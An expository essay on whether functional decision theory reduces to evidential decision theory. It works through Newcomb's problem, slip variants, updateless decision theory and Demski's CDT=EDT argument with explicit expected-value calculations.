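# Does functional decision theory collapse into evidential decision theory?

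## The two decision rules and the claim that they are one

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. Most decision theorists agree that she should maximise expected utility. To do this, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the act with the highest total. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities she should use. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she uses the probability of each outcome given that she performs the act. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she uses probabilities that reflect only what the act would cause.

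Functional decision theory (FDT) is a more recent rival to both. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), and Levinstein and Soares defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), published in the Journal of Philosophy. An agent who follows FDT thinks of her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that her reasoning carries out. She asks which output of that function would have the best results, whereas the other two theories have her compare physical acts.

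Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a relative of CDT. Others, including one person who helped develop the ideas behind it, think the better version is a kind of EDT that replaces "my act" with "the output of my algorithm". Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle in the field, shows why people suspect that FDT is a form of EDT. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in a closed box if and only if she expected the agent to pass up a visible $1,000. A CDT agent takes the $1,000, while EDT and FDT agents both leave it and would give similar-sounding explanations.

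### Conditioning and intervening

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between evidential and causal reasoning with an agent who must choose between picking up a $1 bill and a $100 bill. Someone who hears that she picked up the $1 will guess that she had a reason, such as that a man nearby may be buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had simply taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would be poorer.

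The gap can be large. Suppose that in 10,000 such choices the buyer is there 10 times, and that the agent takes the $1 all 10 times and once more by mistake when the buyer isn't there.

- **Conditioning** means treating "she took the $1" as news. That happens on 11 occasions, and the buyer is there on 10 of them, so the average payoff is (10 × $1,000 + $1) / 11, or about $909.
- **Intervening** means reaching in and making her take the $1 on all 10,000 occasions. The buyer still turns up only 10 times, so the average is (10 × $1,000 + 9,990 × $1) / 10,000, or about $2.

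The $100 bill is worth $100 either way. Conditioning therefore ranks the $1 first and intervening ranks it last.

This calculation wouldn't lead an evidentialist to take the $1, because she can see whether the man is there. An EDT agent conditions on everything she has observed as well as on her act, and once she knows that the street is empty, both calculations value the $1 bill at $1. So the banknotes illustrate the two operations but don't show that EDT goes wrong. Much of the dispute between the theories is about whether an agent always knows enough about the world and herself for the two calculations to agree.

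The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave interventions their standard mathematical form, the do-operator. It applies to a model in which arrows run from causes to effects. To compute do(X = x), one sets X to x, removes the arrows into X, and recalculates only the variables downstream of X. Conditioning leaves the arrows in place, so a change in belief about X also changes beliefs about whatever correlates with X, including its causes. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast as one between choosing acts that would be good news and choosing acts that bring about good outcomes. Schwarz also counts it as an advantage of EDT that philosophers understand probabilistic independence much better than causal independence, since probabilistic independence requires only a ratio of probabilities. This advantage matters more when the supposed causes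 are mathematical.

### The three formulas

Write V for the value of the outcome, A for the agent's physical act, O for what she observes, and F(x) for what her algorithm returns when the observation is x. E stands for expected value, and the vertical bar reads "given". In this slightly lighter notation, Yudkowsky and Soares define the theories as follows:

- EDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | A = *a*, O = *x*)
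- CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | do(A = *a*), O = *x*)
- FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | do(F(*x*) = *a*))

One of the two differences between CDT and FDT is the variable under the do-operator. A CDT agent intervenes on what her body does, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on what her decision function returns.

CDT and FDT also treat observations differently. When a CDT agent observes *y* instead of *x*, she conditions on *y* instead of *x*, and the possibilities that *y* rules out drop from the sum. An FDT agent in the same position intervenes on F(*y*) instead of F(*x*). She uses the observation to work out which entry in her own input-output table she is filling in, and the possibilities it seems to exclude keep their weight. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they would prefer the agent to choose a whole policy, a complete map from observations to acts, but that this makes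 no difference to the problems in their paper.

The third formula involves some self-reference, since the agent's model includes a variable for the output of the calculation she is performing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is harmless. She can have a variable for the output without knowing its value, and a 1938 theorem by Stephen Kleene shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

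A bigger worry is the inputs each theory needs. An EDT agent needs only probabilities. A CDT agent also needs a graph of causes, and Pearl has worked out how to recover such a graph from observation and experiment. An FDT agent needs a graph that also covers logical and mathematical relations and shows what else would change if a given function returned a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares first sketch an operator called "true", which would revise the agent's beliefs on the supposition that some logical sentence is true (for instance, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false). They don't know how to define this operator, so they take the graph as given and reuse Pearl's do-operator. They call finding the graph perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

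### Two calculators

This graph is supposed to capture subjunctive dependence. Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both working out 6288 + 1048. They may differ in design, and no signal passes between them, but if one displays 7336, the other almost certainly does too. By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, two physical systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on it. Newcomb's predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so the two are related roughly as the calculators are. More generally, Levinstein and Soares say that an agent is one instance of an algorithm, and that all the instances vary together in the scenarios an FDT agent imagines.

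This relation doesn't require a shared causal history, although any two calculators on Earth have one. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans and aliens could discover arithmetic independently, at opposite ends of the universe, and their calculators would still agree. They treat causal dependence as a special case of the wider relation. A scribe in Paris who copies down what a calculator displays depends on it both causally and in the wider sense. Mere correlation doesn't qualify. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence, buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink.

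The pink calculators are a weak test, though. If the shared colour is a coincidence, the colour of one calculator is no evidence about the colour of the other, so conditioning gives the right answer too. Two calculators from the same factory batch would be a harder test. Learning that the one in Paris is green would be good evidence that the one in Tokyo is green, but painting the one in Paris would not change the one in Tokyo. Correlations like that, which carry information without any dependence, are the ones that could separate intervening from conditioning. The addition example doesn't separate them, because Yudkowsky and Soares mostly stress how much one can *infer* about one calculator from watching another, which is exactly what an evidentialist has in mind.

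The calculator example also raises a difficulty. The sum 6288 + 1048 could only have been 7336. Likewise, if a fixed algorithm returns "cooperate" on some input, it does so of logical necessity, so an FDT agent who considers the alternative is reasoning about a counterpossible, a supposition that is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the lack of a good account of such reasoning is FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about whether, say, the twin prime conjecture is false, although either it or its negation is probably a contradiction. But a mathematician who does this doesn't know the answer yet. She has logical uncertainty, meaning that she assigns probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 to mathematical statements she has not worked out, and the natural way to handle uncertainty is to condition. The example therefore seems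 to support an evidential version of FDT at least as much as it supports theirs.

### A fourth formula, in a footnote

Yudkowsky and Soares do mention such a version. In a footnote to the FDT formula (the paper's ninth) they write that some functional decision theorists hope for a way to condition a probability distribution on logical facts. With one in hand, the do-operator could go:

- Evidential FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | F(*x*) = *a*)

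They call this "an evidential version of FDT" but do not adopt it because, they say, nobody has a formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences. If the algorithm in fact returns one act, the sentence in which it returns another is logically false, and it is unclear what probabilities given that sentence would be. So they ask for the dependency graph as an input.

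In the footnote, they object that evidential FDT lacks a mathematical definition, but they do not argue that it would give bad advice if someone supplied one. Their own formula has a similar gap, since nobody can yet supply the graph it requires. Elsewhere in the paper they do object to conditioning, arguing that EDT agents preserve too many correlations when they imagine acting differently. That objection concerns conditioning on the act, and whether it also applies to conditioning on the algorithm's output is a separate question.

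With evidential FDT added, there are four rules:

| Rule | What the agent supposes | How she supposes it | What she does with an observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | her physical act | conditions | conditions on it |
| CDT | her physical act | intervenes | conditions on it |
| Evidential FDT | her algorithm's output | conditions | uses it to select which output to suppose |
| FDT | her algorithm's output | intervenes | uses it to select which output to suppose |

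The collapse claim is that the last row and the first row are one theory under two descriptions.

### Wei Dai's version

The evidential approach predates the paper that put it in a footnote. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai (2009) described what people later called updateless decision theory (UDT). His agent is a program that has access to its own source code S and to a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output Y. For each candidate Y, a "mathematical intuition" subroutine supplies probabilities for how the programs the agent cares about would run if S returned Y on input X. The agent returns the Y with the highest expected utility. Eight years before the calculator example, Dai made the same point, noting that the choice also affects any program containing a different subroutine that is logically equivalent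 to S.

Dai's agent does not explicitly update on what it observes. This matters in his first example, counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and the predictor is always right. An agent who would pay ends up with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while an agent who would refuse ends up with $100 either way. An agent who sees heads and conditions on it compares $0 with $100 and refuses. Dai's agent still includes the tails outcome in its expected utility calculation, so it pays. Theories that evaluate choices without conditioning on the observation are called "updateless".

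The 2009 post does not say whether the probabilities for each Y come from conditioning or from something more like an intervention. In later comments under *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, by riceissa (2019), Dai said that UDT had been "evidential-style conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution" from the start. An agent who conditions on "I make this decision" has to say what "I" refers to. Dai's solution was to condition on a statement of the form "source code X outputs Y", which requires the agent to be uncertain about a logical fact. He found this simpler and more elegant than causal graphs over logical facts, and knew of no compelling argument for the graphs. He also granted that the evidential approach had unresolved problems, and referred readers to Christiano's *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018), which discusses conditioning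 on the impossible.

The disagreement may be one reason Dai is not an author of the FDT paper. In an email quoted in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a chat log published by Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, Soares tentatively recalls that Dai declined to be listed as a co-author partly because he did not endorse the paper's emphasis on causal-style graphs. Soares adds that he doesn't want to put words in Dai's mouth. Consistent with this, Dai wrote that people would have wondered what had changed his mind if he had put his name to a paper focused on causal-style decision theory.

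Bensinger goes further in the same exchange. He says Yudkowsky and Soares meant FDT to be committed on algorithms and updatelessness but agnostic between counterfactuals and conditionals. By his account, they used the counterfactual version because they thought it would be easier to explain, and the paper failed to make clear that it left room for conditional versions. The footnote is about the only sign of this agnosticism in the paper, where Yudkowsky and Soares write that functional and causal decision theorists agree, against evidentialists, that counterfactuals should guide action. If "FDT" names the whole family Bensinger describes, evidential FDT is already a member, and half of the collapse claim is true by definition. "FDT" is best taken here to mean the published formula with its do-operator, because the claim then has more content.

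### Garrabrant's three axes

The chat that Bensinger published was between two MIRI researchers, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, and two philosophers at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead. Carlsmith had been rounding FDT off to "updateless CDT", and asked whether anyone had a case where FDT and updateless EDT give different verdicts. Garrabrant answered that two labels were too few. He sorts decision theories along three independent axes:

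- whether the agent identifies with her algorithm or with a physical object;
- whether she evaluates options by conditionals, as in EDT, or by counterfactuals, as in CDT;
- whether she is updateless, or uses everything she has learned.

Plain EDT evaluates physical actions, uses conditional probabilities and updates on observations. The published FDT formula evaluates outputs of the agent's algorithm, uses counterfactuals and does not update on observations. Evidential FDT is the same as FDT except that it uses conditional probabilities, like EDT.

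Demski wanted to divide the algorithm axis more finely. A person might think of herself as a single instance, as all her instances acting together, or as a policy, and he thought someone could grasp the second idea without the third. He had earlier drawn a related distinction in a comment on riceissa's post, whose comparison table lists causal, conditional and logical counterfactuals as three alternatives. Demski preferred to ask separately whether a counterfactual is causal or evidential and whether it is logical. What people call logical counterfactuals are then more or less "causal and logical", and the division also allows for "evidential and logical", which is Dai's combination.

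Garrabrant considers the algorithm axis central to FDT. He reports a general consensus around MIRI for updatelessness, though Demski considered even that still under debate, and both treat the choice between conditionals and counterfactuals as unsettled. Nobody disputes that identifying with one's algorithm departs from textbook EDT. The collapse claim depends on whether an agent that does this still has any use for the do-operator, which is an open question. Garrabrant partly holds that updateless EDT over algorithms is correct for an ideal reasoner, and that the more causal theories are tools for getting approximately right answers when one's beliefs are not ideal.

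### What "the same theory" could mean

People who say that FDT is really EDT may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

On one reading, the claim is that the two rules pick the same option in every decision problem, so one clear counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky and Soares offer one between FDT and ordinary EDT: Parfit's hitchhiker, where a rescued traveller must decide after the ride whether to pay her driver. Counterexamples between FDT and *evidential* FDT are much harder to find. When Carlsmith asked for one, Demski named a single exotic problem, Troll Bridge. Garrabrant thought that to separate updateless EDT from updateless CDT, one has to "cheat" and give the agent strange, non-Bayesian beliefs, but added that all actual agents have beliefs like that.

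On the **same formula** reading, the claim is that E(V | do(F(*x*) = *a*)) and E(V | F(*x*) = *a*) are equal in every model. This is false in general, because the do-operator cuts the arrows into F and conditioning does not. The two are equal when nothing upstream of F carries extra information about the outcome. Whether the claim holds here therefore depends on whether anything can be upstream of a mathematical function's output. An agent may be unsure which function she is running, and which function she runs has causes, even though the value of a function does not.

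Someone might grant that the formulas differ on paper but still argue that the two rules are the same concept, because "intervening on a mathematical fact" doesn't mean anything distinct. With physical causes, one can run an experiment to find out which way an arrow points. But if the only way to draw the arrows out of F is to ask what one would infer from learning F's value, then intervening on F is the same as conditioning on it. Everyday wording doesn't settle the question. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a hostile post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes FDT as taking the act such that "you expect to get the most utility if your algorithm outputs that act", where the "if" could mean either conditioning or intervening.

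Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He doubts that anyone has a good model of supposing a mathematical falsehood, and asks why the agent should have to suppose one. She could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is contingent, since some possible agents choose A. That would remove the counterpossible but leave open which of the two operations to use, because one can either condition on being that kind of agent or intervene on it.

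### From FDT to EDT in two steps

Getting from the published FDT formula to the EDT formula takes two substitutions:

E(V | do(F(*x*) = *a*)) → E(V | F(*x*) = *a*) → E(V | A = *a*, O = *x*)

Conditioning on F instead of intervening on it turns FDT into evidential FDT. This substitution fails in any problem where the agent's output is evidence about something valuable that does not depend on that output. An obvious example would be a problem where a common cause shapes both her algorithm and her fortunes.

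The move from F to A turns evidential FDT into EDT, and the agent again conditions on her observation. The move seems harmless when she has observed nothing relevant and her body reliably does what her algorithm returns, because "my algorithm returned *a*" and "I did *a*" then give her the same information. Schwarz describes a case where they don't. A blackmailer who is very good at predicting people leaves alone those who would refuse to pay. Suppose that an agent's algorithm returns "refuse" when someone blackmails her. Then most likely nobody blackmails her, and she never actually refuses. Suppose instead that she has received the demand and refuses it. Then she has certainly been blackmailed, and the secret comes out. An agent who evaluates the first supposition will favor refusing, while one who evaluates the second will pay.

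## Newcomb's problem: when the two calculations agree

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophy in 1969. In the FDT paper's version, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right in 99% of similar cases put the $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted one-boxing. The predictor has already left, so nothing the agent does now will change what is in the boxes.

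| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent assigns some probability *p* to box B being full. Her act can't affect *p*, so one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. She therefore takes both boxes whatever *p* is.

An EDT agent lets the probability of a full box vary with the act:

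- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An FDT agent asks what would happen if her algorithm returned "one box" or "two boxes". The predictor has a good model of that algorithm, so the chance of a full box is 99% in the first case and 1% in the second. She therefore calculates the same two expected payoffs as an EDT agent.

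Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 as the EDT agent's value for one-boxing, which is almost certainly a misprint for $990,000. They derive the figure from a 99% chance of $1,000,000, and they give $990,000 for the FDT agent on the same odds. One-boxing has the same value under both theories, though the misprint suggests otherwise.

The two agents in the paper, Eve (EDT) and Fiona (FDT), also reason similarly. Eve thinks that if she one-boxes, she very likely has a one-boxing predisposition, and people with that predisposition tend to get rich. Fiona thinks that if her decision procedure returns "one box", the predictor has likely filled box B. The variable that connects act to prediction is the agent's predisposition in Eve's model and the output of her decision function in Fiona's. Eve infers the value of this variable from her act, whereas Fiona sets it directly. Neither believes that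 a signal travels back in time.

### Why intervening on F matches conditioning on the act

We can prove that the two agents must get the same numbers here by following the two substitutions that turn the FDT formula into the EDT formula.

An FDT agent represents the problem as a graph with arrows from F (her algorithm's output) to her act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of box B. The act and the contents together determine the payoff V.

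The first substitution replaces intervening on F with conditioning on F. Whether this changes anything depends on whether there are open back-door paths from F to V. A back-door path is a route through the graph, following arrows in either direction, that begins with an arrow pointing into F. It is open if information can travel along it. The standard example is a common cause C, with arrows to both F and V. Learning F then gives the agent information about C, and so about V, even if F has no effect on V.

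*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines intervention in a way that makes the argument short. In a model like this one, the probability of a complete state of affairs is a product with one factor per variable, which is the probability of that variable's value given the variables with arrows into it. Intervening to set F to *a* means deleting F's own factor and setting F to *a* in the others, while conditioning on F = *a* means keeping every factor and dividing by P(F = *a*). If no arrow points into F, then F's factor is P(F = *a*), so dividing by it has the same effect as deleting it. The two calculations therefore give the same probabilities and the same expected values.

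Suppose now that some variables Z do have arrows into F. The two expectations are then

- intervening: E(V | do(F = *a*)) = Σ E(V | F = *a*, Z = *z*) × P(Z = *z*)
- conditioning: E(V | F = *a*) = Σ E(V | F = *a*, Z = *z*) × P(Z = *z* | F = *a*)

where each sum runs over the values *z* of Z. They differ only in their weights, since only the agent who conditions revises her beliefs about Z. But if no back-door path is open, Z carries no further information about V once F is known. The term E(V | F = *a*, Z = *z*) is then the same for every *z*, and the weights make no difference.

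The second substitution replaces F with the act, A. If the agent always does what her algorithm returns, "F = *a*" and "A = *a*" are true in exactly the same cases, so conditioning on one is the same as conditioning on the other.

The full argument needs four conditions:

- No open back-door path connects F to the payoff.
- The agent's act always matches F.
- She has observed nothing that depends on F, and F makes no difference to the payoff in the situations that her observations rule out.
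- Every option has a probability above zero.

The condition about observations is needed because only the EDT agent conditions on them. Harmless observations can change the options' values without changing their ranking. If the agent has noticed that it is raining, an FDT agent's average still includes the dry days, but they add the same amount to every option. Counterfactual mugging shows why the condition needs its second half. The coin doesn't depend on F, but the $10,000 on tails does, and an agent who conditions on heads leaves that payoff out of the calculation. In Parfit's hitchhiker the observation itself depends on F, since a traveller whose algorithm returns "don't pay" never sees the city. The smoking lesion involves a common cause. The probabilities must be positive because P(F = *a*) or P(A = *a*) is the denominator of a conditional probability, and in the five-and-ten problem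 the agent's logical reasoning makes that denominator zero.

Newcomb's problem meets all four conditions if the agent isn't certain what she will do. The condition most open to doubt is the absence of a common cause, because something made the agent the kind of person who one-boxes, and the predictor must have learned about her somehow. Fiona's graph has no common cause because the prediction depends on F itself, and nothing causes the value of a mathematical function. But suppose that instead of modelling the agent's reasoning, the predictor went by her birthplace, which happens to be an excellent guide to which algorithm people run. The prediction would then depend on something upstream of F. Intervening on F would not change the contents of box B, so an FDT agent would take both boxes. The predictor's 99% track record is compatible with either method. The agreement between the theories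 therefore depends on the predictor tracking the agent's decision procedure, which the usual telling of the problem implies but does not state.

### Why the CDT agent gets a different answer

The same graph shows why the CDT agent disagrees with the other two. An open back-door path connects the act to the payoff, running back to F and then forward through the prediction and the contents of the box. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an EDT agent one-boxes because of this path. A CDT agent cuts it when she intervenes on her act. There is no open back-door path from F to the payoff. When an FDT agent intervenes on F instead of her act, the route through the prediction becomes an ordinary forward path, so she can use the CDT agent's operation and still get the EDT agent's answer.

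Yudkowsky and Soares give their own condition under which all three theories agree. The act must cause every correlation between itself and another variable, except its correlation with F. The choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill on an empty street meets this condition. Newcomb's problem doesn't, because the act correlates with the contents of box B without causing them. The paper then uses Newcomb-like problems to tell the three theories apart. The original Newcomb's problem separates CDT from the other two, but it can't separate FDT from EDT. The paper's condition is too narrow to show that FDT and EDT agree here, since it covers only cases in which CDT agrees as well.

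The paper's condition also assumes that the act matches F. Suppose the agent in the banknote case reaches for the wrong bill 5% of the time. Her expected value conditional on taking the $100 bill is $100. If she intervenes on her algorithm's output, the expected value of "take the $100" is 0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $1 = $95.05. She makes the same choice either way, but the three expected values are no longer equal.

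### When the hand slips

Newcomb's problem can include that kind of slip. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that the difference between identifying with one's body and identifying with one's algorithm looks irrelevant for an evidentialist. Evidence about what she decides here and now is also evidence about what agents like her decide, and vice versa. Yudkowsky and Soares say, under their diagram of the problem, that their results still hold if the agent's predisposition is strongly but imperfectly correlated with her act. Neither paper includes the calculation.

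Suppose that 5% of the time, the agent's hand slips and does the opposite of what her algorithm returns. The predictor predicts the algorithm's output, F, with 99% accuracy but can't foresee slips. Before deciding, the agent thinks F is equally likely to be "one box" or "two boxes".

If she conditions on F, the chance of a full box is 99% or 1% as before, and the slips matter only for the $1,000:

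- F is "one box": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $990,050
- F is "two boxes": 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $10,950

If she conditions on her act, she first has to work out what the act says about F. Given that she takes one box, there is a 95% chance that F was "one box" and a 5% chance that her hand slipped. The probability of a full box is therefore 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941. Given that she takes both boxes, it is 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.059. So:

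- she takes one box: 0.941 × $1,000,000 = $941,000
- she takes both boxes: 0.059 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $60,000

Both calculations still favour taking one box by a wide margin, but their values now differ. Intervening on F gives the same figures as conditioning on F, because the slips open no back-door path. The values differ only because the act is no longer an exact substitute for F.

The agreement is less robust than the even prior makes it look. The result of conditioning on the agent's act depends on how sure she already was about her algorithm, while the result of conditioning on F does not. Changing only the prior gives the results below.

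| Prior probability that F is "one box" | Given that she takes one box | Given that she takes both | Given F is "one box" | Given F is "two boxes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $941,000 | $60,000 | $990,050 | $10,950 |
| 99% | $989,479 | $833,203 | $990,050 | $10,950 |
| 99.999% | $989,999 | $990,814 | $990,050 | $10,950 |

In the last row, the EDT agent prefers two boxes. She is so sure her algorithm returns "one box" that if she found herself taking both, she would attribute it to a slip. The predictor doesn't foresee slips, so box B would still be full and she would get an extra $1,000. With these numbers, she starts to prefer two boxes once her confidence passes about 99.995%, and a lower slip rate only moves that threshold closer to 100%.

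An agent could easily reach this level of confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Fiona, if she is smart enough to follow her own reasoning, should be almost certain that she one-boxes. They consider the objection that someone who is nearly sure the box is full should take both, and reply that Fiona doesn't because when she imagines two-boxing, she imagines her decision function returning something else, in which case the box is probably empty. An evidential FDT agent can give the same reply, since she conditions on F being "two boxes" and gets $10,950 however unlikely she thinks it. An EDT agent whose hand sometimes slips can't give this reply. If she works through the first row of the table and becomes sure enough that she will one-box, she ends up in the last row and changes her mind. If she then becomes equally sure that her algorithm returns "two boxes", two-boxing still has the higher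 expected value, $11,001 to $10,186, so she has no reason to switch back.

As MacDermott and colleagues say, evidence about the act is always some evidence about the algorithm. But an agent who already knows her algorithm's output learns very little about the algorithm from her act, and for her, replacing F with the act can reverse the decision.

### Demski's argument that CDT equals EDT

Abram Demski, one of the MIRI researchers in the 2021 exchange, had earlier turned this effect into a general argument. In *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, he complains that people often give the CDT agent a causal model and the EDT agent a separate probability distribution without checking that the two are consistent. He proposes giving both agents the same Bayesian network, a graph of variables connected by arrows, with a probability table for each variable. The CDT agent reads the arrows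 as causes, and the EDT agent uses only the probabilities.

When the two theories use the same network, they can differ only because the CDT agent cuts the arrows into her act. Cutting them changes the calculation only if the act is evidence about its parents, the variables those arrows come from. If the agent has already observed all the parents, her act is no further evidence about them, and the two calculations are the same. Any argument for preferring one theory to the other must therefore involve a parent she hasn't observed.

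In Newcomb's problem, that unobserved parent is F. Demski notes that people commonly add a variable for the result of the agent's abstract algorithm, with arrows to the agent and to any simulations of her. He notes that this variable lets an EDT agent one-box, but argues that an agent with enough self-knowledge in effect observes that variable.

His theorem makes this precise for agents who choose mixed strategies, meaning probabilities for each act instead of a single act. It has four main assumptions:

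- The agent gives more than a small minimum probability ε only to acts that maximise her expected utility.
- She gives every act at least ε, so that she can condition on any of them.
- She knows which mixed strategy she has selected. (Decision theorists call a choice that survives this knowledge *ratifiable*.)
- Nothing influences the act except the selected strategy.

Under these assumptions, the strategy screens off the act from everything further upstream. Once the agent knows that she takes both boxes with probability 95%, say, her act is a matter of chance and gives her no evidence about the predictor. CDT and EDT agents then assign the same value to each act and can settle on the same strategies. In Newcomb's problem, both two-box as often as the rules allow. With ε at 5% and a predictor who tracks the strategy, they average $10,950, as in the slip variant. Demski also proves an approximate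 version for agents who know their strategy only approximately. The gap between the two calculations shrinks as their self-knowledge improves.

He presents these proofs as versions of the tickle defence, an older argument that an agent who knows her own motives learns nothing more about them from her act. Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion by proposing that a deliberating agent should treat her acts as evidentially independent of the past. Schwarz discusses this proposal in *A dutch book against CDT?*, a blog post on the last chapter of the book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. On this view, the box is equally likely to be full whichever act she considers, so an EDT agent expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes and takes them.

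If Demski is right about self-knowledge, EDT comes to agree with CDT on taking both boxes, which moves it further from FDT. EDT and FDT agents then agree in Newcomb's problem only while the EDT agent remains unsure about herself. The argument therefore doesn't support the collapse claim, even though it shows two supposedly rival theories giving the same advice.

Demski's conclusion doesn't extend to evidential FDT, for a reason he gives himself. He considers whether the agent should choose between whole strategies by comparing their expected utilities, and grants that this would undo his conclusion. He sets the option aside because an agent who already knows her strategy can't also condition on having a different one. But an evidential FDT agent does something very close to that option. She conditions on her algorithm's output, so she must be at least slightly unsure what it is. His argument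 still implies that, for her, conditioning on F and intervening on F must agree if F has no unobserved parents, as the proof above showed.

Demski became much less optimistic about the argument after a discussion, according to a note at the top of the same post. His framework couldn't represent XOR blackmail, where he thought there was an intuitive notion of causation that EDT agents would not learn by experimenting. In *CDT=EDT=UDT* he added two broader reservations. Each of his arguments for equating CDT and EDT had relied on every act having non-zero probability, and a perfect predictor can make that impossible by showing an agent a scene only if she will respond to it in a certain way. His networks also treated whatever the agent observes as true, so an agent who sees a full box can't wonder whether she is inside the predictor's simulation, where the box isn't real.

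He moved for a while to a framework by Jessica Taylor that allows for this kind of doubt. In it, CDT and EDT agents can behave updatelessly if they reason in the right way about which instance of themselves they are. He had to weaken that claim too, after Wei Dai pointed out that agents following the three theories differ in how well their instances coordinate. He has since marked the post as advocating a direction he no longer endorses. The theorem still holds under its assumptions, but he gave up the view that they describe every decision worth arguing about.

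### Extreme priors

In 1977, Wolfgang Spohn drew a serious objection to EDT from the requirement that every option have positive probability. As Yudkowsky and Soares report it, an EDT agent with sufficiently extreme beliefs about her own choice can be made to do anything, regardless of what she knows about the world. If she is certain that she will one-box, "she two-boxes" has probability zero and she can't condition on it. The EDT formula leaves such acts out, so she one-boxes because it is the only option left. If she is certain that she will two-box, she two-boxes for the same reason. Her belief is accurate in both cases. Two EDT agents could know exactly the same things about the predictor and differ only in what they expect of themselves, yet the one-boxer would average $990,000 and the two-boxer $11,000.

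Defenders of EDT usually reply that no sensible agent is ever quite certain what she will do, since a cosmic ray could strike her brain at the wrong moment. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a dilemma based on this possibility. An agent must choose between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and if she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray has hit her, so she expects to lose $900 by taking it, and she takes the $1. Her belief about what taking the $100 would indicate is accurate, because she takes it only when a ray has hit her.

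They use the case to show what goes wrong when an agent conditions, but the result depends on what she conditions on. Suppose a ray strikes one time in a million and the agent gives a probability of one in a billion to her algorithm returning "$100". If she conditions on taking the $100, the probability that a ray is responsible is about 99.9%, and the act is worth about −$899. If she conditions instead on her algorithm returning "$100", the chance of a ray is still one in a million, and the option is worth almost exactly $100, against about $1 for the alternative. An evidential FDT agent therefore takes the $100. The dilemma is another slip variant with a near-certain prior. The error again comes from conditioning on the act instead of on F, so the dilemma gives no reason to prefer intervening on F to conditioning on F.

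The evidential FDT agent does get into trouble when the probability is exactly zero. If she is certain that F is "one box", conditioning on "two boxes" is undefined for her too. An agent who follows the published FDT formula avoids this problem, because her model includes a table of what follows from each value of F, even values she is sure F doesn't take. Demski makes the corresponding point about CDT, whose followers can use their knowledge of the problem's structure to reason about an act of probability zero. So even in Newcomb's problem with no slips and no common cause, the do-operator is useful to an agent who is completely certain of her own output. But its results are only as good as the table, and filling in the table raises the problem of counterpossibles again.

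### Does agreement show that the theories are the same?

FDT, evidential FDT and EDT recommend the same option to an agent who meets the four conditions. The conditions hold in a substantial class of problems, including Newcomb's problem, which made people suspect a collapse. If theories count as the same when they recommend the same choices, this agreement gives the collapse claim some support, but only within that class.

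This agreement gives much less support to the idea that FDT and EDT are identical, because clearly different theories can agree on Newcomb's problem. MacDermott and colleagues compare six decision theories, and five of them recommend one box. One of the five is an updateless version of CDT, which is not a kind of EDT. Its followers intervene on their whole decision rule, and they one-box because the prediction is causally downstream of that rule. But they defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, where EDT and FDT agents cooperate.

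Melissa Fusco, discussing CDT and EDT, describes the two rules as different ways of *supposing* that one performs an act. Each starts with the agent's probabilities and produces new ones in which the act is certain. Two such procedures can agree for some starting probabilities and not others, and the proof above gives the conditions under which conditioning and intervening agree. To show that they are one procedure, someone would have to show that these conditions can never fail, or that an agent has no reason to care about the cases where they do.

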